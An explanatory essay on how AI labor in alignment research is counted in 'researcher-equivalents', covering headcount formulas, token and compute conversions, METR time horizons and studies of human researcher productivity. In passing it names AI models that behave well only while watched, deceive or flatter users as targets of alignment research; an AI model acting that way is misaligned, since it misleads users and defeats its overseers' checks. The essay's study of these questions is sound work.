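# What an automated researcher counts for: measuring AI labor in alignment research

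## The claim that AI will supply thousands of alignment researchers

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it, like other machine learning research, involves training models, running experiments on them and studying the results. The rest is working out what to test, such as ways for a person to supervise a system that knows more than they do, or to tell a trustworthy model from one that behaves well only while someone is watching. Few people do this work. Since 2022, AI companies, forecasters and safety researchers have proposed that AI systems could do most of it, and they often express the expected contribution as a number of human researchers or years of human research.

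The unit behind such statements is the researcher-equivalent, an amount of AI work that supposedly matches one human researcher's. Writers use it with different researchers and tasks in mind. Some mean the best people in the field, while others don't have anyone particular in mind.

### Where the idea came from

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, set out the idea in *Alignment MVP* (2022). An MVP, or "minimum viable product", is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's version was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. He argued that the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and that automation would let an organization turn computing power, and therefore money, into alignment progress. He thought the system could do this without being smarter than the best human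 experts, because it would work faster and try more things in parallel. People often find it easier to judge an idea than to have one, so they could pick the best of a hundred or even a million machine-made proposals. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) then made "training AI systems to do alignment research" one of the company's three lines of work, aiming to hand over almost all of the mental labor involved.

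The best-known statement is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which announced a team led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was to solve the alignment of superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) within four years, using a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. It would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run that system on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align stronger systems step by step. The announcement did not specify which human "human-level" referred to.

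Leike gave figures for the plan in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. If AI progress became very fast, Leike said, automated researchers could keep up by doing "thousands of years of equivalent work" every week. Even one thousand years of work in a week would require 52,000 full-time staff working at human pace. Leike also spoke of millions of virtual human equivalents. But when Filan asked what a human-level researcher would look like, Leike described a system that can't be counted as a number of people. It would be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and OpenAI would hand over one type of task at a time, across the whole team, rather than replace employees one by one.

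The claim has since become more common, and its numbers have grown. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, where Leike now works, wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that thousands of AI agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Links For February 2026*, summed up Leike's current hope as throwing "thousands of effective researcher-years into the problem in a few months", but that figure is the blog's own. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike gives no headcount and asks only for a model "as good as us at alignment research" that people can trust to do it. For AI research in general, Chan, Winter and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), put a single company's potential workforce at millions of top human researchers or more.

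### The headcount formula

Most of these figures rest on the same short multiplication:

researcher-years = copies × serial speed × time in years

A researcher-year is the work one person does in a year. A copy is one running instance of an AI model, and a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers can hold. Serial speed is how fast one worker completes steps that must be done in order, measured here as a multiple of human speed. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed for three months therefore do 1,000 × 10 × 0.25 = 2,500 researcher-years of work.

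Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), based on interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, used the same arithmetic. The interviewers asked the researchers to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a human, which they counted as 900 times the mental labor. The total would be the same for 900 copies at human speed or one copy at 900 times human speed, but only the fast copy would sooner finish a long series of experiments in which each depends on the last.

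*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* gives a fuller version, in which a cautious developer has a lead of some months over its rivals and uses it to work on alignment. The essay assumes that 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's work. Each simulated researcher then works at five times human speed, or fifteen times after allowing for machines that run all day while people work eight hours. The result is 15,000 researchers who each do fifteen months' work in every month of the lead, or nearly 19,000 researcher-years a month. (The inputs support about 40,000 researchers, because the essay applies the round-the-clock allowance to the speed but not to the total.) The essay describes the rate of 100 tokens a second as "more-or-less made up" and adds that AI systems will have a very different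 spread of talents from humans. If it took 1,000 tokens to match one second of human work, the same computers would supply only a tenth as much research.

The formula that gives 2,500 researcher-years in the small example leaves out whom the AI system was compared with, which tasks were tested, and how much of the work is duplicated. Suppose the tenfold speed comes from a test in which the system and an ordinary software engineer each wrote and debugged the same programs. The total is then 2,500 years of an ordinary engineer's time, and a comparison with a leading scientist or a first-year student would have given a different speed and total. The total also covers only programming, because the test didn't time the system on choosing a question or interpreting a surprising result. Finally, the copies do 2,500 years of separate work only if they do different things. If the thousand copies fall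 into groups of ten, and every copy in a group runs the same experiment, the company gets only 250 years of distinct programming work.

Forethought dealt with the first two of these gaps by assuming that each copy had the skills of the employee it replaced. This is reasonable in a thought experiment, but a forecast or a safety plan has to show that the copies will have those skills.

### Why the grade of the human matters

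The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), gives the most careful argument for the strategy, and the argument depends on the grade. Carlsmith wants AI labor because safe superintelligence may take a great deal of difficult work in very little time, while human researchers are slow and scarce. Carlsmith argues that if humans working alone could eventually align a superintelligence, they could also build an automated alignment researcher, since that is no harder. They could then finish the job with its help, because its labor adds to their own. In a talk on the same subject, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith calls this labor "the equivalent of more human labor".

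The last step holds only if the extra labor is as good as the human labor that would have been enough. Carlsmith ensures this by requiring the system to perform every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. With a lower standard, the argument is not convincing. Suppose a reliable test for deception in AI models needs ten years of work by top researchers because it depends on an idea that few people would ever have. Ten years of work by median engineers on a company's technical staff would yield many well-built experiments around the wrong idea. A thousand such years might produce the right one, or no number might be enough. Chan and colleagues concede in the supplement to their estimate that a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

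The amount of research still matters when its quality is high enough. Carlsmith lists several ways the strategy could fail, including the case in which research at the top human level would have solved the problem but people did not do enough of it, for lack of time, money or computing power. Judging how likely that is requires a number of researcher-years at the quality the problem demands.

### Three meanings of "equivalent"

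An AI system can match a human researcher by doing the same job, meaning that an employer could give it all of the researcher's responsibilities and never need to pass any back to a person. Carlsmith's standard and Leike's "as good as us" are both of this kind.

A system can also match a researcher by taking the same time on the same task. This equivalence is the easiest to test, because the experimenter chooses the task and times it. The experimenter can also specify precisely which humans the system is compared with. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared methods devised by AI agents with methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the agents' best methods did better. The result covers only failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery of the user,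 and no other part of a researcher's work.

Finally, a system can match the researcher in the progress that results, so that after a year the field has advanced as far as it would have with one more person in it. Safety plans need this kind of equivalence. It is measured in "effective researcher-years", the years of work by humans of a stated grade that would have brought the same progress as the AI labor.

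All three measures give different results for an AI system that builds and runs experiments twenty times as fast as a good engineer but never picks a problem worth solving. Measured by speed, it equals twenty people. It cannot do a researcher's job, because somebody else has to choose the projects. Left to itself, it also adds nothing to progress, however many copies the company runs, because the copies only produce more experiments that nobody needed.

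A human researcher who takes one week to find a good problem and nine weeks to carry out the project finishes five projects in a fifty-week year. If the AI system carries out the projects instead, the nine weeks shrink to a little over two working days. The researcher can then spend every week finding the next problem, and the pair finishes fifty projects a year, as many as ten such researchers working alone. The system has therefore contributed the work of nine people. A second copy would add nothing, because the first is already idle for half of each week. The headcount formula would still count a thousand copies as 20,000 researcher-years over the same period.

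The case is artificial because it assumes that the researcher cannot find problems any faster. Leike also offers an answer to it in *Alignment is not solved*, suggesting that models with poor judgment could try many things, and that people or other models could then filter the findings and repeat the most interesting ones to confirm them. A system that needed a hundred attempts where a good scientist needs one could still be equivalent to the scientist in progress, though not in time worked, if each attempt took few resources and the filter worked.

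### Engineers and researchers

Much of the confusion comes from the word "researcher", which covers two kinds of work that Leike described to Filan. The first is ordinary machine-learning engineering, which means implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second is deciding what to do, from large questions, such as how to make progress in understanding the inside of a model, to small ones, such as what to do after finishing a paper. Leike expected the AI industry to automate the engineering anyway, but thought alignment teams would have to work on the decision-making themselves. OpenAI advertised for both kinds of worker under separate titles, research engineer and research scientist, but called its planned AI system a researcher.

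*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work differently, into empirical research, conceptual research and engineering. Empirical research is designing and running experiments. Conceptual research is trying to understand what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. Making a particular AI system better aligned, for example by checking its training data, is classed as engineering rather than science. Empirical research is the closest fit to present AI abilities. But Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual research, even though the people who run experiments now also design the measures, which is often the hardest part. An AI system that can run any experiment against a given measure would therefore qualify as an empirical researcher under this definition, but would still depend on someone else for the measure.

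*Alignment is not solved* reports that by the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude models wrote almost all of its alignment team's research code, most of which people had written by hand in January. Around the same time, an informal poll asked the team's managers how many staff they would give up to keep their AI tools. Their answers ranged from 10 to 25% of headcount, or two to five people on a team of twenty, whereas the models would have replaced nearly the whole team if the job were only writing code. The poll was casual and the models have improved a good deal since, but it is a rare case of people who run alignment research estimating AI's help in headcount.

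Leike draws a hopeful conclusion from the same experience. The team spends only a very small part of its time on decisions that call for research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments well, so automating everything else would let its members do far more. A researcher who spends one week in fifty on such decisions could in principle get through fifty times as many projects, compared with ten times as many for the researcher in the earlier example. Either way, the gain depends on the remaining humans choosing as well at the new pace as they did at the old one, and the first researcher would have to choose fifty projects in the time one used to take.

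## Turning computing power into a number of workers

The headcount formula starts with a number of copies, and a company's computers limit how many it can run. Forecasters estimate the size of an AI workforce by dividing the computation the hardware can do in a day by the amount they think matches one person's day of work. They can estimate the hardware's capacity to within a factor of ten or so. The computation equivalent to a person's workday is harder to estimate, and workforce estimates for one company's chips range from 100,000 to 80 million.

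### Counting in tokens

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. It first estimated how many tokens the company's model GPT-5 could produce in a day. Epoch AI put OpenAI's computing power for running models, rather than training them, at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip), enough for about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens. Epoch AI also made an estimate from usage data. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% for customers who connect their own software to the model, makes 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and settled on 19 trillion.

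The next step is to convert tokens into workers. People think at around 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. A "worker" here is someone thinking in words for eight hours. The calculation doesn't account for what the person thinks about or how well, and it treats a GPT-5 token as equal in value to a token of human thought.

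Epoch AI doubted that last assumption, so it also used software tasks that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour working day therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens a day is enough for 2.4 to 24 million workers. Each of these workers is equivalent to a hired programmer who finishes eight separate one-hour jobs a day. On this estimate, GPT-5 uses between 3 and 33 tokens for every token of human thought counted by the thinking-speed method.

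Epoch AI kept both methods because the ratio depends on the task. GPT-5, for example, translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would need to think it through. The combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

That figure of 7 million is a number of human workdays per day, so it already includes any advantage in speed. OpenAI could reach the same total with 700,000 copies that each work ten times as fast as a person. Entering 7 million in the headcount formula as the number of copies and then multiplying by ten for speed would count the speed twice. The figure also assumes that OpenAI moves every chip now serving customers to the new workforce. If OpenAI gave alignment research 1% of this capacity, that would be the equivalent of 70,000 human workers, several times the roughly 10,000 people that Epoch AI estimates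 work at all the leading AI companies combined.

The blog post *Compute as People* uses money to make the conversion instead. It takes what AI agents cost on METR's tasks, at the prices AI companies charge, and calculates how much chip time the same money would rent. On tasks that models can already do, each hour of expert work corresponds to about half an hour on an H100. Applied to the 480,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate, that rate gives the equivalent of about 2.9 million people working eight-hour days. This is close to the lower end of the range from timed tasks, as expected, since the method uses the same kind of human worker.

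### Counting in brains

An older method compares the hardware with the human brain. Epoch AI tried it on the same chips, assuming that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. That is nearly 10^20 operations a day, so 10^25 operations would run about 100,000 brains for a day. This is about a seventieth of the 7 million (Epoch AI calls the gap 500-fold, which doesn't match its own figures). The count is also very uncertain, because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, and a tenfold error in that estimate changes the count tenfold.

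This method counts any human brain, running day and night, as one worker. Counting only eight hours a day would raise the total to about 350,000. The method can't distinguish a top researcher from a beginner, since their brains are about the same size. It estimates how many minds the chips could support if AI software needed as much computation as a brain does, without measuring any work, and present software needs a different amount. If the estimate of 7 million is right, GPT-5 does a day's work with about a twentieth of the computation that a brain does in eight hours, but only on the tasks it can do.

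### The millions of top researchers

Chan and colleagues show how they reached their figure of millions of top human researchers in the supplement to their paper. They follow Epoch AI's method with round numbers:

10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

The result is 20 million, and they allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The 10^13 is roughly the number of tokens OpenAI can generate. The 5 × 10^5 comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents wrote an average of about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours.

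So one worker here is a researcher whose day's work equals one such run. The half-million tokens are what the agents used, regardless of what they achieved, so a failed run still counts as a day of research. The agents also read far more than they wrote. According to the benchmark's paper, as quoted in *Compute as People*, an average run took in 29 million tokens and put out 499,000, at a cost of about $123, while the human experts cost about $1,855. Chips tend to be less productive when working with very long texts because they wait for data from memory, so hardware that can generate 10^13 tokens a day in short chats may generate fewer in research runs.

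The word "top" comes from an assumption rather than from the arithmetic. Chan and colleagues openly assume that AI systems will reach expert level in AI research and will then cost about as much to run as today's systems. If an expert-level system needed ten times as many tokens for a day's work, the 20 million would fall to 2 million, and if it needed a hundred times as many, to 200,000. The assumption could also be too pessimistic. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, so an expert-level system that was expensive at first might not stay expensive for long.

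The essay's guess of 100 tokens per second of human work falls within the range of the other estimates. The thinking-speed method implies about 8 tokens per second, the RE-Bench runs about 17, and the timed software tasks between 28 and 280.

### Newer and larger counts

The hardware has grown quickly since Epoch AI's estimate. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a later study from the same group, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component of AI chips, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. They found that the computing power produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. This count covers the whole industry, not one company, and slow data-center construction could delay it. Because the same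 chips can run at least ten times as many workers if the workers are less capable, a headcount is easy to inflate when it doesn't state how capable they are.

Total token use has also outgrown the 2025 figures. Hale (2026) reported in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* that by July 2026 China alone was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day. At 240,000 tokens per person per day, that would equal the thinking of more than 580 million people. But the tokens came from many models and were used for all kinds of tasks, so the figure is a poor guide to how much skilled work the models did.

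OpenAI has published a count that doesn't rely on tokens. In mid-August 2026, its research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday, according to the investor Tunguz (2026) in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*. Tunguz asks whether the gain comes only from machines working 24 hours a day while people work eight, since one agent running around the clock would log three agent-workdays. The count measures workers by running time, regardless of how much the agents get done.

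### Which tasks the workers can do

Epoch AI's figure of 7 million digital workers covers only tasks that AI systems can already perform. Epoch AI points out that people can do many things that current models can't do with any amount of computing power. For those tasks, the number of digital workers is zero. The headcount therefore depends on the task, which a single total doesn't show.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the two quantities. One is the supply of AI labor:

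X = ν × Z

Z is the computing power available for running AI systems, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is how much work each unit of computing power does on tasks that AI can perform. Tadepalli chooses the units so that X is measured in researcher-equivalents. The other quantity is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Buying twice as many chips doubles X but leaves this share unchanged. The extra workers can therefore only do tasks that AI could already do, and the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

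The separation works in theory, but it depends on how one treats quality. Tadepalli assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within any one task, so a system that does the task superbly is equivalent to one that does it adequately and cheaply. That is reasonable for cleaning a dataset, but less so for designing a test for deception, which may depend on one rare idea.

### METR's time horizon

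To find out which tasks AI can do, many forecasters use METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

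log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, and a and b are numbers that METR estimates for each model. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(a/b). With t in minutes, a model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 has a horizon of 2^7 = 128 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is 77% on a task of about half an hour and 35% on one of just over four hours.

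The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task also counts as long only if it is a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. By this standard, Epoch AI's case of a programmer with eight one-hour jobs does not show that GPT-5 can do a job that takes a whole day.

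Models have since passed that length. METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Tadepalli uses a faster rate from METR's data for the period since 2023, a doubling every 131 days. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

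*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and tasks that call for judgment. Models did worse on the judgment tasks than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing tests is a large part of alignment research, so a 12-hour horizon on software tasks does not mean that a model can do 12 hours of an alignment researcher's job.

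Even on METR's own tasks, the horizon isn't a sharp limit. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Tadepalli treats the horizon as a cutoff below which a model can do every task, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. The calculation uses the mix of short and long tasks in METR's suite. It would apply to alignment research only if that research had a similar mix and its tasks were hard because of their length.

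Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

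### Whose time sets the clock

The people METR times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR says they have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The machine-learning tasks are closer to alignment research than the software tasks, but the people who did them had less experience. An hour in METR's measurements is an hour of a capable professional's time, and METR does not present its contractors as the best researchers at a leading AI company.

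The workers being counted are also new to the work. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would be quicker. If an experienced employee needed a third of the time, Epoch AI's 2.4 to 24 million workers would equal 0.8 to 8 million experienced employees.

This may be part of why AI does less well on companies' own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from models' general benchmark scores. But METR also warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with complete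 instructions and automatic scoring.

The recorded times also have weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian report that typically only about four people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of tasks, METR had too few usable attempts and relied on an expert's guess instead. Guesses are more common for long tasks, according to Cotra, who works at METR. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times for new tasks from the performance of AI models. This would save money, but no person would have worked some of the "human hours" in a headcount.

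*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these choices matter. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28 to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, an hour on a long task would represent the work of a stronger engineer than an hour on a short one, and the doubling time could change too.

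## How unequal human researchers are

An hour of a strong engineer's time is worth more than a weak one's, and anyone who converts AI work into an equivalent number of researchers at a given skill level has to know how much more. Scholars have studied such gaps since the 1920s by comparing people's papers, patents, working hours and pay. Their ratios range from about two to several hundred, partly because some studies compare the best people with those in the middle and others with the worst.

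### Papers and patents

The oldest evidence is a count of papers. Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, tallied how many papers each author had to their name in a set of tables for physics and in an index of chemistry papers, where he used only surnames beginning with A or B. Both sets of data roughly fitted one rule:

xⁿ × y = constant

Here y is the number of authors with x papers each. The exponent n was 2.02 for physics and 1.89 for chemistry, and Black (2004), in *Lotka's law*, describes it as often nearly 2. If n is exactly 2, there is one author with ten papers for every hundred authors with one paper. About 60% of authors have only one paper, according to the book chapter *Frequency and Rank Approaches to Research Production. Classical Statistical Laws*, so the median author has one.

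The rule is a poor guide to the most prolific authors, who are rarer in Lotka's data than it predicts. Lotka fitted his lines to only the first 17 points for physics and the first 30 for chemistry. If the rule held for all authors, the most prolific author in a thousand would have about 600 papers, 600 times the median. The counts reflect opportunity as well as ability. An author with one paper may be a student who soon left chemistry, while an author with thirty may be a professor with a long career and a large laboratory.

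William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, limited the comparison to professional researchers. For his 1957 paper, described in the essay *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, he collected figures from his own laboratory, other national laboratories and university departments. Papers and patents per person followed a lognormal distribution (the logarithm of output follows a bell curve), with most people producing little and a few producing a great deal.

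Shockley suggested that this happens because a researcher must clear several hurdles to publish a paper. He listed eight, including thinking of a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write, and persisting after criticism. If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second and so on, then

output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone whose chances are 50% above average at each of the eight hurdles publishes about 26 times (1.5⁸) as much as the average person, because the advantages multiply even though no single skill is extraordinary. The model gives a lognormal distribution because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend toward a bell curve.

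Such people are rare if the eight skills are unrelated, since only one person in 256 would be even slightly above the median in all of them. They are more common if the skills are correlated. Under the same model, a researcher who almost never recognizes a worthwhile result will publish almost nothing, however good the other seven skills are. But a co-author can supply the missing skill, so someone who publishes little alone may still add a lot to a team.

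The essay's readers suggested another explanation, cumulative advantage. Early success brings money, students and collaborators, which bring more success, so two equally able people can end up with very different records. An AI system with a top scientist's abilities would reproduce only the part of that scientist's output that came from ability.

For a lognormal distribution, one number fixes the gap between the top and the middle:

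output of the best in a thousand ÷ median output = e^(3.09σ)

The spread in researchers' output can be measured by σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output. If output is lognormally distributed, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile produces about 5 times as much as the median researcher when σ is 0.5, 22 times as much when it is 1, and 103 times as much when it is 1.5. A small change in the estimated spread among ordinary researchers therefore greatly changes the estimated output of the best ones.

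### The tenfold programmer

The most famous ratio for engineers came from a study designed to compare two ways of debugging. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) tested whether programmers fix errors faster at a live terminal than when they hand in a program and wait for the result. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, one to work out algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. They debugged one program at a terminal and the other with a two-hour wait for each run.

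The terminal was faster, but programmers differed widely. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. The time to write the two programs varied by 16 to 1 and 25 to 1. People repeated the 28-to-1 figure for decades, often to support the idea of a "tenfold programmer" who does the work of ten.

The figure compares the best of twelve people with the worst, so it doesn't measure how many median programmers a top one is worth. Sackman and colleagues attributed the spread to a long tail of poor performers. They wrote that one poor performer could use as much time or money as 5, 10 or 20 good programmers, and they recommended finding ways to weed such people out. An employer who did so would save a lot of money without hiring anyone exceptional.

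The 1967 journal issue that published the first report also carried Lampson's *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, which faulted the report for not considering what its numbers meant. According to Shape of Code, a blog on evidence in software engineering, the ratio became famous anyway after a widely read journal printed the table in 1968.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reanalyzed the raw data. The 28-to-1 ratio mixes people who worked at a terminal with people who had to wait for results, and within either group the largest ratio is 14 to 1. Three of the twelve also wrote in a low-level machine language instead of the recommended one, and two of those three were the slowest of all. Without the three, the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1. Prechelt still thought this justified talk of a tenfold difference, but only between the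 fastest and slowest people. A best-to-worst ratio also tends to grow with the number of people tested, because a bigger group is more likely to include somebody very slow.

Prechelt then collected working times for 614 people and 61 tasks from other experiments. In each group, the typical member of the slower half usually took about twice as long as the typical member of the faster half. The ratio between the slowest and fastest quarters was usually 2 or 3 to 1. A 1984 field study of 166 professional developers, which Prechelt cites, found a ratio of 1.9 between the halves. If working times are lognormal, a 2-to-1 gap between the halves means σ is about 0.5, and the fastest programmer in a thousand is about five times as fast as the median one.

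Most of the people in Prechelt's data were computer science students, and some of them finished sooner by doing worse work. Better programmers may also write better programs rather than finish sooner. When people reviewed code for defects, their times varied little, and Prechelt suggests that differences in ability affected the quality of the reviews instead. The experimenters had also chosen the tasks, so a programmer with excellent judgment about what to build could not use it.

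### When a star scientist dies

Counts of papers and hours leave out what researchers do for one another. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) estimated this for leading life scientists by comparing the co-authors of 112 who died suddenly with similar co-authors of stars who lived. After a star died, the co-authors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

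The fall was steeper for co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's, and for co-authors of the most cited stars. It was no steeper when the star had good connections at the main US funding agency for medical research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas rather than a patron. Each star in the data had 47 co-authors on average, so an average loss of 5 to 8% adds up to the work of two to four co-authors, which a count of the star's own papers would leave out.

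A star scientist's death affects a whole field differently. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared 3,076 narrow subfields whose stars had died (452 stars in all) with 31,142 whose stars were still alive. After a death, papers by the star's collaborators in the subfield fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish confidently from no change.

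The new papers came mainly from scientists who moved in from other fields, and many were important. People who had never worked with the star published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found little sign that stars had used money or journal posts to keep outsiders away. The prospect of challenging a leading figure seems to have been enough to discourage outsiders.

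A star can therefore help close colleagues and hold back potential rivals at the same time, and a measure of the star's contribution to progress would have to include both effects, as well as the star's own papers. The 2019 analysis excluded those papers from its counts, so the rise does not mean that a field is better off without its star. Life scientists tend to work in small, separate subfields, and the economists warn against extending the finding to sciences with a different structure. Both studies also define stars broadly, as roughly the top 5% of the profession, so they provide little evidence about the best scientist in a thousand.

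### Counting researchers by what they cost

Economists who study the growth of whole industries can't examine each researcher's work, so they often use pay to adjust for quality. The best-known example is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who calculate

effective researchers = research spending ÷ annual pay of a skilled worker

For the US economy as a whole, the figure for a skilled worker's pay is the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If a skilled worker earns $100,000 a year, an industry that spends $10 billion on research has 100,000 effective researchers, and a scientist who earns $1 million counts as ten of them.

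The method lets economists compare research effort across decades in which wages rose a great deal. In the study's 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that US research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while economic growth per effective researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. They also found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many effective researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

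Effective researchers in this sense measure research spending, not headcount. As the OECD points out, that spending also covers equipment and materials. An AI company that spent $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on chips for their experiments would have five times as many effective researchers as it would if only payroll were counted. The "effective researcher-years" in safety plans measure progress instead.

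Pay measures the quality of individual scientists only if one who earns ten times as much also contributes ten times as much. According to the essay on Shockley's paper, he observed that the best researcher in a laboratory might earn only 50 to 100% more than the average one while producing at least ten times as much. Managers could therefore get more research for their money by hiring the most productive people, even at unusually high salaries. On those figures, a count based on pay would treat the best researcher as equal to at most two average ones.

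### Superstar pay in AI

In AI, pay may overstate how much researchers differ in quality. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts annual pay at around $50,000 for a postdoc (a researcher on a temporary contract after a doctorate), about $1 million for many researchers at leading AI companies, and over $30 million for the stars. If pay measured quality, one star would equal 30 of those company researchers or 600 postdocs.

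Epoch AI argues that the real gap in quality could be much smaller, because of what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a very large market and a larger amount of lesser work is a poor substitute for it. At the 2012 Olympics, Usain Bolt won the 100 meters by 0.12 seconds, little more than 1% of his time, and got far more attention and reward than the runner-up. Billions of people could watch the race, and no number of slower runners could substitute for a faster one.

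Both conditions plausibly hold at a leading AI company. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year running its models. One researcher can find a change that cuts this bill by 1.1%, another can find one that cuts it by 1%, and the company can use only one of the two changes. The better change saves $110 million a year instead of $100 million, so a researcher who is 10% better is worth $10 million more a year. If a few cheaper researchers could find the better change together, the company would hire them instead, and the premium would disappear.

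Epoch AI thinks that very good researchers often can't replace a star, because a company has computing power for only a limited number of large experiments. In its example, a star learns something useful from three of every ten experiments and a very good researcher from two. The star is only one and a half times as productive, but adding a second very good researcher may not make up the difference, because both may draw the same two lessons.

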